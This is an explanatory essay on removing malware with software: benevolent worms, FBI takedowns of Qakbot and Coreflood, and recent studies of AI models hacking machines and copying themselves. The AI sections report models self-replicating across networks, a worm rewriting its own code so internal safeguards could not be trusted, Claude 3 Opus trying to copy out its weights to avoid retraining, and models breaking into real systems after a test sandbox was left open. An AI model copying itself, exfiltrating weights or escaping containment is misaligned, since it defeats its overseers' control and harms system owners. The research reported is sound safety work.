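# Hunting rogue software with software: good worms, forced uninstalls, computer immune systems and defensive AI agents

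## What is hunted, and what a hunter does

Programs that cross a network to delete other programs date from the early 1970s. In 1971 Bob Thomas of the American research company BBN wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between mainframe computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Creeper damaged no data, but on each machine it printed a line of text that dared the reader to catch it. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a later version that copied itself to the next machine instead of just moving there. In 1972 Tomlinson wrote Reaper, the first program made to delete another that moved between machines. It travelled over the same network and deleted Creeper.

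Neither posed much of a threat. At most 28 machines on the ARPANET ran the operating system that Creeper required, their operators were collaborators in the project, and Tomlinson needed their permission to run anything. He reported no unintended effects. Later hunts have rarely been this easy. The unwanted program may be on hundreds of thousands of machines, most of the owners do not know it is there, and its author wants it to stay.

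A hunter is any program or AI agent that someone sends to find and remove unwanted software. People have disagreed for decades about which hunters to release, and some would release none. Some would release one worm to remove another. Others would leave the job to police forces and courts, or build defences into each machine, modelled on an animal's immune system. Now that AI models can install working copies of models on other machines, some people also propose sending AI agents to pursue those copies.

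### Worms, botnets and what it takes to clean a machine

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help. The word came into computing from fiction, and the idea of a useful worm is about as old as the name. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) opens with a passage about a fictional network "tapeworm" that nobody can kill while the network exists. It then describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto with programs that spread a single computation over several machines.

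A worm has to do three things to reach a new machine, which Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, call discovery, exploitation and replication. It scans the network for machines that respond and identifies the services they run. It then uses a weakness in one of those services, such as a programming error or an unchanged default password, to run commands on the machine. Finally, it copies its code to the machine and starts it, and the new copy repeats the process from there. A traditional worm's author writes all of this in advance, often for only one weakness. WannaCry, which disrupted critical services across 150 countries in 2017, was a worm of this kind. Guan and colleagues point out that patching the one weakness is enough to stop it.

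If each copy of a worm makes *n* attempts to infect other machines before someone shuts it down, and a fraction *p* of those attempts succeed, it leaves *np* new copies on average. The worm spreads while *np* is above one and dies out when it is below. A hunter can therefore eliminate the worm without catching every copy at once, as long as it shuts copies down early enough to keep *np* below one.

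Many infected machines also belong to a botnet, a set of computers that take orders from one operator, who may use them to send spam, flood a website with traffic or install more malware. The orders travel over a control channel, either through servers that the infected machines contact at intervals or through links among the machines themselves. An investigator who seizes the servers can cut the whole botnet off from its operator, and can sometimes order the malware to delete itself. A botnet that relies on links among its machines has no central servers to seize. A worm may have no control channel, in which case even its author cannot order it to stop.

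People talk loosely of "cleaning" an infected machine, but the word covers three separate jobs:

- **Patching** closes the weakness through which the malware came in. It lowers *p* for the next attempt and does nothing about a copy that is already running.
- **Removal** stops the running copy and deletes its files. That lowers *n*, but any infected neighbour can reinfect an unpatched machine.
- **Blocking its return** takes more work. Someone has to change the passwords that the malware stole, close any entry points it left behind and cut its link to the operator.

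A hunter can do one of these and neglect the others, so the number of machines it is said to have "removed" a worm from may be higher than the number that stayed clean. A hunter can also mistake a harmless program or machine for an infected one, which is called a false positive. This does little harm if a scanner needs the owner's approval before it deletes anything, but a great deal if the hunter acts by itself on a million machines.

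### Three questions about any hunter

Hunters differ in many technical ways, but we can sort them well enough by whether they copy themselves, whether they enter machines without consent, and who can stop them.

A counter-replicator, also known as a good worm or white worm, is a self-copying program released to remove another program or to close the security hole that program uses. Because it copies itself, it can reach machines that nobody has listed, perhaps as fast as the worm it targets, but its author soon loses track of how many copies there are and where they run.

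An owner who installs antivirus software accepts some risk of a false positive. When a stranger's program enters a machine to remove malware, the owner bears the risk of a mistake without having agreed to it. A forced uninstall, in which an authority removes malware from a machine without the owner's prior consent, raises the same problem. A court order may make the removal lawful, but the owner still learns of it only afterwards, if at all.

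How long a hunting program's mistake lasts depends on who can stop the program. Antivirus software stops when the computer's owner switches it off. Welchia, a 2003 worm that removed another worm, copied itself onto strangers' machines, and nobody controlled it after its release. In 2023 the FBI removed the Qakbot malware through the botnet's own control channel. The owners of the infected computers had not agreed beforehand, but the uninstaller did not copy itself, and the FBI could stop sending it at any time.

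Welchia involved copying, trespass and loss of control, but a program can copy itself without trespassing or escaping control. A company could release a counter-replicator on its own network, with full consent and a working stop command, and most of the objections to Welchia would not apply.

### What AI systems can now do

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside its developers' and users' control. An AI worm is a worm that uses a language model to choose its actions on each new machine. The two can overlap, but an AI worm may also do what the criminal who launched it wants, in which case it is a more capable tool for ordinary crime.

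To spread to a new machine, an AI model has to copy more data than an ordinary worm does. Its weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model, can take up a hundred gigabytes or more. The new machine also needs software to run the model and a harness, the program that passes the model's output to a command line and feeds the results back. In most cases it also needs a GPU, the kind of processor that usually runs AI models.

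Researchers at first mostly tested the separate skills that self-replication requires. Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a suite of 86 tasks in 20 families that covered getting resources, extracting model weights, setting up on new computers and staying there. In 2025 they found that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

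In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested hacking and self-replication together. They set up an attacking machine and a target machine on an isolated network, and gave the target a web application with one deliberate weakness. A single prompt told the model to break in, obtain login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness, and no human helped after that. A run counted as successful only if the new copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%).

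Those percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40 runs and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82, which lowers their rates over all runs to about 73% and 15%. Neither model copied itself. Outsiders have no access to the weights of Claude or GPT, so both models installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model that anyone can download. The Qwen models did transfer their own weights, so their results are the relevant ones for self-copying in the strict sense. The small Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs it did not refuse, also 33%, on a single GPU. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47.

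The newer models in the comparison improved on the older ones in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, was no better at breaking in but far better at moving the files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine.

The copies could also make further copies. In one trial, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, when the team ended the trial. The trial shows that such a chain is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed. In a separate series against different targets, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.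 At 6%, a copy would need about seventeen attempts, on average, to produce one successor.

The main objection to these results is that the targets were easy to attack. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues largely concede this. Each target had one easily exploited weakness, no defensive software, and login details that real web applications rarely expose, and the prompt named the machine to attack. They think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step.

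Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that the size of the models and the suspicious traffic would limit real-world spread. They worry less about out-of-control models than about criminals who automate known techniques. A transfer of 119 gigabytes, the size of the larger Qwen model, ought to stand out on an office network. It would be harder to notice at companies that work with AI, which have many of the GPUs and routinely make transfers of that size.

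Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, addressed part of the gap in June 2026 by letting an AI worm find its own targets. They built an imitation corporate network of 33 virtual machines running a mixture of operating systems, each machine with at least one planted weakness, and released the worm from one attacking machine. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. It identified the weakness in 82% of attempts and gained administrator control in 44%. It then started a new copy of itself on 88% of the machines it controlled, so roughly 39% of attempts produced a new copy. Over 15 runs, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network.

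The design is distinctive because the worm does its reasoning on the machines it infects. Copies on machines without a GPU send their requests to copies on machines that have one, and if one of those goes down, the requests move to another. The attacker pays for no computing after the launch, and no AI company can cut the worm off. In the main runs, however, a shared pool of laboratory GPUs did the reasoning, because the team had only 30 and wanted to run several networks at once. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a victim's own GPU in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The researchers accept that the speeds in the main runs may therefore be optimistic. Every machine was vulnerable and none ran defensive software, so Palisade's critics could raise the same objection here.

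The Toronto experiment has two implications for hunters. First, patching is less effective against an AI worm, because a worm that finds one hole closed can look for another. It can also exploit newly published weaknesses. The researchers planted some that had become public only after the model's training and supplied published information about them, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Second, a stop command inside an AI hunter would presumably be unreliable. The worm rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, so the team trusted no safeguard inside an infected machine and enforced its limits from a layer of software that the worm could not reach.

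Such a worm could also be harder to recognise. Copies of a traditional worm are often so alike that a scanner can match them to a known sample. In the Palisade runs, each copy had its own file locations, startup scripts and method of transfer, and the finished copy looked much like a legitimate AI server, which makes false positives likely. The Toronto worm left regular traces in network traffic and login records, but its makers had deliberately given it no means of hiding.

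Both experiments assumed that GPUs were available, but most machines on the internet don't have a suitable one. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested how far a model could get without them. Their team at Anthropic bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and ran a single model of 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers among its weights) across them. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, where a token is a word or part of one. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for every target, which would be slow at that speed, and Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to take days to double. Even so, if it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, with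 no central point at which to shut them off.

The Anthropic team also tested the steps of replication. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. In a sealed-off test on eight emulated Android devices, GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model, spread to all eight in four out of five trials. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps, and the researchers call the result an upper bound. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, the sizes that might run on such devices, can do many of the steps one by one but make mistakes when they string them together. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this simplified task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators may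 be possible soon after.

The very smallest models are noticeably less capable. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

In all of these experiments, people told the model to spread. There is less evidence on whether a model would do so unasked. Air and colleagues cite a finding that Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. The same authors also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

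No public report up to October 2026 describes a self-sustaining AI replicator outside a laboratory. O'Reilly knew of none in May, Guan and colleagues say that their worm never left its sealed network, and the Anthropic researchers wrote in October: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. That is fair in one respect, because botnets have run on cheap household devices for years. The nearest thing to an escape so far resulted from a mistake. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems as though these were part of the exercise. Axios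 does not report that the models copied themselves.

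## The case for releasing a worm to remove a worm

A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Many owners never do, and many machines have nobody looking after them, such as a web server left running long after its project ended. In June 2001 Microsoft published a patch for a weakness in its web server software. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that on 19 July the Code Red worm used that weakness to infect more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. They report an estimated cost of more than $2.6 billion, including later strains.

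The case for releasing a second worm begins with these neglected machines, because warnings and antivirus products mostly reach people who were already paying attention. A worm that searches for targets the same way as the first and enters through the same weakness should reach the same machines. It cannot enter machines whose owners have already patched them.

Supporters can also point out that the owner of a router in a botnet often notices nothing, while the people the botnet attacks have no way to fix the router. And a machine that one worm can enter is open to any other worm that uses the same weakness. If somebody is going to break in this week anyway, the owner may well be better off with an intruder who repairs the weakness. This argument works best for machines that are already infected. For a machine that is only vulnerable, it depends on a guess about how soon an attacker would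 arrive.

### Cohen's benevolent viruses

The American computer scientist Fred Cohen performed the first documented experiments with computer viruses in 1983 and became the best-known advocate of useful ones. He defined a virus as any program that alters other programs so that they carry a copy of it, even if the copy differs somewhat from the original. The definition doesn't mention harm, which he thought depended on how people used the program. Worms travel by themselves rather than inside other programs, but Cohen's argument concerns self-copying and so applies to them too.

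Fred Cohen made the case in a 1991 paper, "A Case for Benevolent Viruses", in which he wrote that researchers had not "adequately considered the potential for beneficial uses". USC Viterbi, the engineering school of the University of Southern California, gives the example of maintenance viruses, which would do an administrator's routine chores, such as deleting old files, freeing disk space and checking for errors. In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he says that these viruses do only what people would otherwise do by hand, and that they also save labour by distributing themselves. An administrator with a thousand machines would not have to install the software on each one.

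Cohen also had a more ambitious idea, described in IT World Canada's *Viruses*. He suggested building systems around programs that move through a network and add machines as needed, so that a program keeps running as machines join and leave the network. He wrote two bill-collection programs for Unix to illustrate the idea.

None of these programs hunted other software, but virus writers had already come close. *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, by the virus researcher Bontchev, describes Den_Zuko, an IBM PC virus that removed an older virus called Brain and took its place. Several people then wrote "anti-virus viruses", hoping for a cure that would spread fast and update itself. Users found them as unwelcome as any other virus, and Bontchev's main complaint was that the people who wrote them could not control them after release.

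Cohen's work suggests a way to limit where a useful virus can spread, though it depends on who runs the network. In the Alive interview, he complains that people talk about viruses as if they were independent, when a virus can do nothing without an environment that runs it. Whoever designs the environment can therefore decide where the virus may go. In his research on defences, Cohen listed three ways to do this: limiting what users share, how far they can pass on what they receive, or what programs can do. For instance, if a network lets information flow only in certain directions, a virus can reach only the parts downstream of its starting point.

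Cohen developed those limits to contain malicious viruses, but they would also contain a maintenance virus. A company that built its network this way could work out how far the virus could spread before starting it. Few networks had such limits. In Cohen's tests on a shared Unix computer, run with the administrators' consent, a virus gained every user's privileges in half an hour on average. The open internet has no owner who could impose such limits, so a counter-worm released there needs limits written into its own code.

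Cohen's colleagues disliked the idea. He told Alive that academics had tried to block his research grants and that a conference had censored his paper on benevolent viruses. WeLiveSecurity (2008), a security blog, describes the benevolent virus as a popular old idea that people keep reinventing and that antivirus researchers generally dislike.

### Code Green and CRClean

In August 2001 a new worm, Code Red II, began to spread through the same weakness as Code Red. It also left a back door on each server that let anyone who knew of it run commands. Within a month, two programmers had published the code for counter-worms on BugTraq, a mailing list about security weaknesses. Herbert HexXer wrote Code Green, and Markus Kern wrote CRClean.

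Code Green has an active design, meaning that it goes looking for machines to fix:

1. From a machine it already occupies, it probes other internet addresses for vulnerable web servers.
2. When it finds one, it enters through the weakness that Code Red II uses.
3. It removes Code Red II and the back door, if they are there.
4. It installs the patch.
5. It starts probing from the new machine.

CRClean is passive, and contacts another machine only after that machine has attacked it:

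1. It sits on a web server and listens.
2. When a copy of Code Red II attacks the server, CRClean notes the address the attack came from.
3. It attacks that address through the same weakness, which Code Red II leaves open on the machines it infects.
4. It removes Code Red II from the attacking machine.
5. It installs itself there and goes back to listening.

Code Green and CRClean differ most obviously in the traffic they generate. A scanning worm does much of its damage by clogging networks with probes. Each infected machine that Code Green cleans stops sending Code Red II's probes and starts sending Code Green's, and it would continue after Code Red II had gone unless something stopped it. CRClean sends at most one counter-attack for each attack it receives, so its traffic stops as Code Red II dies out, without a stop command or a clock.

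Code Green can reach more machines than CRClean because it can patch a vulnerable server before Code Red II arrives. CRClean only responds to attacks from infected machines, so it can't protect a server in advance. It also spreads slowly at first, because most of Code Red II's probes miss the few machines running it. CRClean spreads fastest when Code Red II is widespread and slows down as it removes infections, so the last infected machines may wait a long time to be cleaned. It may never reach some of them, because several computers can share one public address and the counter-attack may not get through to the right one.

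CRClean's intrusions are easier to justify than Code Green's, because CRClean enters only servers that have just attacked it, while Code Green breaks into servers that have harmed nobody. The attack is also good evidence of infection. Code Red II has to set up a two-way connection before it can attack, so the source address is hard to fake and CRClean should produce few false positives. The server's owner still hasn't consented, though, and afterwards hosts a program that breaks into other people's machines.

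A milder version of CRClean leaves out the fifth step. Volunteers would install it on their own servers, and it would clean any machine that attacked them without copying itself. Its author would know roughly how many copies existed and where they were. But the number of listening machines would grow only as fast as people volunteered, a limit that self-copying was supposed to remove.

Nobody knows how well either design would have worked, because neither author seems to have launched his worm and there is no known outbreak of either. LinuxSecurity reports that HexXer left Code Green for users to assemble if they wanted to, with a warning that he would "not take responsibility for any damage". Kern deliberately broke CRClean's code before he posted it. Two years later somebody did release Welchia, a worm with an active design, and it caused a good deal of harm.

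Both designs also rely on Code Red II always entering through the same weakness and leaving it open. An AI worm may do neither. The Toronto worm used different weaknesses on different machines, and a similar worm could close each one after entering. A counter-worm with one fixed way in would then reach only some of the infected machines. To follow the AI worm everywhere, it would probably need its own language model and the hardware to run it, which would make it a second AI worm. The passive design would still learn the address of an infected machine when that machine attacked, whatever weakness the attack used, but it would also need a way into the machine.

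### Linux.Wifatch

Linux.Wifatch, which spread among home routers and other connected devices, is the best example of a counter-replicator that somebody actually released. An independent researcher discovered it in November 2014 when he noticed processes on his home router that were not part of its software. The security company Symantec (2015) studied the program for months and published a description.

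Symantec believes that Wifatch got in mostly through Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a device remotely, by trying weak or default passwords. Once inside, it shut Telnet down so that nobody else could get in that way, and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the firmware, the device's built-in software. It then tried to remove well-known malware. Each device also joined a peer-to-peer network that distributed updates to Wifatch.

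One Wifatch module set security camera recorders made by Dahua to reboot once a week. Symantec guesses that Wifatch could not defend these recorders properly and that its developers settled for regular reboots, which would kill running malware and return the recorders to a clean state.

Symantec estimated that Wifatch had infected tens of thousands of devices. Security Affairs' *The mystery behind the Internet-of-Things vigilante malware* reports that most were routers and internet-connected cameras, that 83% ran on ARM processors, and that China had the most infections, followed by Brazil with 16%.

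Investigators searching hard for a hidden purpose placed an insider in Wifatch's peer-to-peer network to monitor it, according to *The mysterious case of Linux.Wifatch* (2015), the summary of a conference talk. Symantec watched for months and saw no malicious activity, and it found no code for attacking websites or for any other criminal use. Wifatch's creators had made little effort to hide how it worked, and had even left in debugging messages that made it easier to analyse. Symantec did find general-purpose back doors that would have let the creators run anything they liked on any of the devices. Wifatch obeyed only commands that carried its creators' cryptographic signature, which made it harder for someone else to take over the network.

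SecurityWeek (2015) reports that Symantec's researchers avoided calling Wifatch malware because it did nothing malicious, but Symantec also noted in its description that Wifatch infected devices without consent, as malware does.

After Symantec wrote about Wifatch, its creators replied with a Q&A. They said they had written it to learn, to understand, for fun and "for your (and our) security", in that order. They felt bad about using other people's devices but argued that the benefits should outweigh this. Removing malware that scans saved bandwidth, killing programs that mined bitcoin saved electricity, and Wifatch prevented thefts of passwords and money, they said. They added that it entered only devices with no real protection, using passwords that anyone could try. They said that an ethical program, by the standard of the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, needs a free licence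 and has to ask before it acts, and they thought they were halfway to meeting that standard.

They answered the question "Should I trust you?" with "Of course not, you should secure your device." They promised not to misuse the devices, but said the promise was no help because somebody could steal their signing key or, more likely, find a bug that let anyone in.

Wifatch shows that a counter-replicator can reach tens of thousands of untended devices and run for months without any reported disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that the devices were better off. Symantec counted infections, but nobody seems to have measured how much malware Wifatch removed or how many devices stayed clean. Its creators gave no figures for the savings they claimed. The protection was also temporary, because resetting a device removed Wifatch and could leave the weak password in place, allowing Wifatch or something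 worse to infect it again. Many devices were still unprotected in 2016, when Mirai built a large botnet by trying default passwords, much as Wifatch had.

### White worms for connected devices

In October 2016, botnets of connected devices attacked Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites, and cut off access to Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and other sites. A programmer named Linsky soon offered a counter-worm for the kinds of devices that the Mirai malware infected. According to Bitdefender, the worm would change a device's password to a random or device-specific one and then delete itself.

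Self-deletion is an attractive safeguard because it leaves no network of infected devices for anyone to take over. But a worm that has deleted itself can't change the password again if the device is reset. An owner who doesn't know the new password may have to reset the device to get back in, which usually restores the old default. The writer at Bitdefender had a more basic objection, that logging into other people's devices and changing their settings without permission is illegal in the United States, the United Kingdom and many other countries.

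*AntibIoTic* (De Donno, Dragoni and colleagues, 2017) sets out a much fuller design, meant to correct the faults of Wifatch and similar programs and produce a worm that owners would be "happy to see" on their devices. The worm borrows its architecture from Mirai, whose source code was public, and would work roughly as follows.

A copy of the worm scans for devices that accept well-known passwords and reports each one to a central control server. The server then breaks in and loads the worm onto the device. The worm removes any malware it finds, blocks further intrusions and tries to tell the owner about the weakness and how to fix it. If the owner fixes it, the worm shuts itself down.

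If the owner does nothing, the worm tries to install itself so that it survives a reboot, and then to change the administrator's password. If it cannot change the password, it tries to update the firmware. Once either fix succeeds, the worm removes itself. If a reboot wipes out the worm before it has finished, the control server detects that the device has stopped sending its regular signal, waits for it to come back and infects it again.

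This deals with the main weakness of Wifatch, whose protection lasted only until a reset. De Donno and colleagues compare their design with Wifatch and two other self-appointed protectors, Hajime and BrickerBot, and claim that only AntibIoTic secures devices permanently by acceptable means. BrickerBot's method was also permanent, but it destroyed the device. The drawback of persistence is that an owner who reboots the device to remove AntibIoTic will get it back, and can refuse it only by securing the device.

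Telling the owner is the most appealing of the safeguards, but its design is incomplete. De Donno and colleagues do not say how long the worm should wait for an answer before it changes anything, or how an owner who missed the message would learn the new password. Many of these devices have no screen, and their owners may never look at the settings page, so the notice is least likely to reach the people who most need it.

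AntibIoTic's administrators can call off the whole operation through its control server, an option that Code Green lacked. But the server is also a single target for anyone who wants to steal the botnet. De Donno and colleagues would limit the administrators' powers as far as possible, ideally to shutting down the whole botnet or releasing a single device. But the server can also send every device new modules and commands, so a thief who seized it might not be bound by that limit. The researchers accept that someone could hack the botnet and misuse it, and they insist that any such project be open source so that owners can see what it does and volunteers can help keep it secure.

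AntibIoTic has no expiry date either. Each copy ends when its device is secure, so a copy could stay indefinitely on a device it can clean but cannot fix. A date after which every copy deletes itself would be a simple backstop if the server failed. Welchia had one, so an expiry date is not enough to make a counter-worm safe, but it does limit how long a mistake can last.

De Donno and colleagues admit that their proposal means breaking into devices without explicit consent, which is a crime in several countries. They reply that in some places an owner who takes part in an attack by failing to secure a device may also be breaking the law. They write that nobody should take this path, because it could backfire and expose private data to criminals or intelligence agencies. They say they suggest it only because the situation is "beyond any control". They present a design but leave building and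 testing it to future work.

Later proposals would limit what a white worm may do. Molesky and Cameron (2019), in *Internet of Things*, argue that the technology will not be viable until its makers confine it to specific devices and harmless actions. Both limits are sensible, but the second is hard to apply. A new password, for example, is a nuisance only to owners who log in, and a worm cannot easily identify them. Ferronato (2020), in the University of Twente thesis *IoT White Worms*, drew up requirements and design guidelines, built a proof of concept, and concluded that a worm that follows them is a feasible and effective way to protect devices. This strengthens the technical case but does not show whether such a worm would behave as well on millions of devices its author has never seen.

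The legal objection would largely disappear if owners agreed in advance. In 2016, SC Media reported a suggestion that an antivirus company could use Linsky's approach "in an opt-in manner, rather than as a worm". The company could then test the program on known devices, warn its customers and stop if something went wrong. But owners who sign up for a security service rarely leave a default password on a camera for years, and the argument for a counter-worm began with devices that nobody maintains.

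## The case for removal by authorities

Machines in a botnet contact the operator's servers for commands, even if nobody maintains them. Police who take over those servers can therefore send their own commands to neglected machines too, without having to search for them as a counter-worm does or release anything that copies itself.

Sending removal commands through a seized control server avoids most of the trouble with counter-worms. Only machines running the malware will contact the server for commands, so false positives should be rare, and no scanning clogs the network. The police can test their command beforehand on the one program that will receive it. They can end the operation by switching off the server, and people can complain to a named agency if it goes wrong. But vulnerable machines that are not yet infected never contact the server, so the police cannot patch them this way,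 whereas Code Green would have.

### The Qakbot operation

Qakbot began in about 2007 as a program for stealing bank logins. It usually arrived by email, through a malicious attachment or link. By 2023 its operators were selling access to infected computers to ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. In its warrant application, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) describes a company that paid a ransom of about $100,000 in 2021. Roughly $48,000 then went to an address that a Qakbot administrator had supplied.

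Qakbot's operators ran the botnet through three tiers of servers. Tier 1 consisted of victims' computers on which the operators had installed an extra "supernode" module. These supernodes passed messages between the other infected computers and the rented servers of Tier 2, which connected them to Tier 3, where the orders came from. Each copy of Qakbot held a list of 10 to 20 Tier 1 addresses and tried them every one to four minutes. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted 853 active supernodes in 63 countries in June 2023 and noted that they changed often. This made Tier 1 hard to block, but all routes through it led to Tier 3.

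The FBI gained access to much of this infrastructure, including computers that the administrators used, and obtained the botnet's encryption keys. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that it also got into the online panel from which criminals controlled the botnet. The FBI's *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703* (2023) adds that information from the administrators' computers helped it identify other servers that ran parts of the botnet. The warrant application sets out four steps for the removal itself:

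1. The FBI identifies the computers currently serving as Tier 1.
2. An FBI computer contacts each of them with Qakbot's own commands and keys, and tells it to replace the supernode module with one that the FBI has written. The new module contains a new encryption key, which locks the operators out.
3. The FBI tells the Tier 1 computers to pass messages to an FBI server instead of Tier 2.
4. When an infected computer next asks for orders, the FBI server tells it to download an uninstaller.

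A judge approved the plan for US computers on 21 August and allowed 14 days to carry it out. Researchers at the security company Secureworks were watching the botnet, and the company's *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* puts the first delivery at 23:27 UTC on 25 August, about when the operators' own servers stopped responding.

The second step was more intrusive than the word "uninstaller" suggests, because the FBI temporarily ran its own software on victims' supernodes and used them to relay other victims' traffic.

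Eckardt (2023), in *QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis*, took the uninstaller apart and found a very small program that contained only what was needed to stop Qakbot. Qakbot's parts exchange messages through a named pipe, a channel between programs on the same computer. Qakbot generates the pipe's name from the computer's name, the user's name and the disk's serial number, so the name differs from one computer to the next. The FBI's program computed the name the same way and sent a shutdown command that Qakbot's developers had built in, probably for their own updates.

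The FBI could remove Qakbot for good by shutting it down because of the way the malware hides. To avoid scanners, Qakbot deletes its own file and startup entry once it is running, then restores them when the user shuts the computer down. Qakbot's built-in shutdown command skips the restoration, so there is nothing left to run after the next restart.

Eckardt found that the removal would fail on two kinds of machine. The program would crash on some older Windows computers because they lack a Microsoft software library it needed. Copies of Qakbot from before November 2022 did not recognise the command that delivered the program, although in tests the server kept sending it to them anyway. Eckardt thinks neither failure matters much, because a surviving copy could find either no server or only one that the police controlled.

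The FBI told the court that it had tested its files extensively and reviewed their source code, and that the files would not affect other software or collect the contents of anyone's computer. The server kept internet addresses and routing information so that the authorities could notify the owners. The uninstaller did not remove other malware that had come in through Qakbot, such as ransomware or a password stealer. It therefore did one of the three jobs of cleaning, which is removal, and part of another by cutting the link to the operators. Patching would have helped little against malware that arrives by email. The authorities also recovered more than 6.5 million stolen credentials and gave them to two websites where people could check whether theirs were among them.

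Roger Grimes of the security training firm KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that clean-ups of this kind used to be rare and that many experts had opposed them, because a botched removal can make matters worse. He thought the FBI had got this one right.

### How many computers were clean afterwards

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that authorities identified over 700,000 infected computers, including more than 200,000 in the United States, and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine adds that they also seized 52 servers.

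The 700,000 is a count of computers that, according to the warrant application, had active infections at some time between September 2022 and 15 June 2023. Shadowserver, an internet security charity, received a copy of the operators' database from the FBI. Its *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) describes the database as a record of over 700,000 infections between July 2019 and August 2023. It is unclear how two such different periods produced the same total. Shadowserver also warns that some of the "victims" were probably security researchers running Qakbot on purpose.

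The number cleaned was much smaller. Krebs on Security put it at "tens of thousands", and the Justice Department's announcement gives no figure. If that is right, the FBI cleaned between 3% and 14% of the computers it had identified. Many of the others had presumably lost the infection already, through antivirus software or a new computer. That explanation fits the 200,000 American machines less well, because the application describes them as apparently still infected that summer. Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector* makes the understandable mistake of saying that the operation removed Qakbot from over 700,000 computers.

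Removal also makes the result harder to check. Shadowserver normally finds infected machines by watching for their attempts to contact a control server, and warns the network's owner. Machines stop making those attempts once Qakbot is removed, even if they still have other malware that Qakbot installed. Shadowserver had to base its warnings on the historical database instead.

### Coreflood and the operations that followed

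American officials had been far more cautious twelve years earlier. Coreflood was a program that recorded keystrokes to steal money from bank accounts. In April 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, the government seized five control servers and 29 domain names and replaced them with substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States contacted a substitute server, the server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The program started again whenever the computer restarted, then contacted the server and received the same command. Owners who wanted to keep Coreflood running could opt out.

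The government could have sent Coreflood a command to uninstall itself but decided against it. Barry Greene described the decision to Krebs on Security as "baby steps." He was president of the Internet Systems Consortium, the nonprofit whose servers sent the stop commands.

The servers sent no stop commands to computers abroad, so those computers served as a rough control group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) compares daily requests for orders from the two groups. Within ten days, requests from American computers had fallen by nearly 90%, and those from foreign computers by more than 75%, so most of the fall happened without any stop command. The department attributes this to the seizure, which it says prevented Coreflood from updating itself anywhere and let antivirus companies catch up. The FBI had also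 notified more victims in the United States, so the stop command may explain little of even the remaining difference. Requests are also a rough measure, since one computer may restart several times a day and the count ended on Good Friday, when many offices were closed.

The stop command also helped with the cleanup at one hospital network, where Coreflood had infected about 2,000 of 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, the staff could investigate and repair the damage without having to stop a data leak at the same time.

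The FBI later uninstalled Coreflood, but only for owners who agreed in writing. By June, it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers at 24 organisations, none of which reported any harm (Krebs on Security, 2011). Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle* reports that the botnet shrank by more than 95% in total. The FBI then switched off its server, which took a lot of staff time to monitor. It accepted that Coreflood would start running again on the computers that still had it, and relied on the seized domain names to keep the criminals from reaching those computers.

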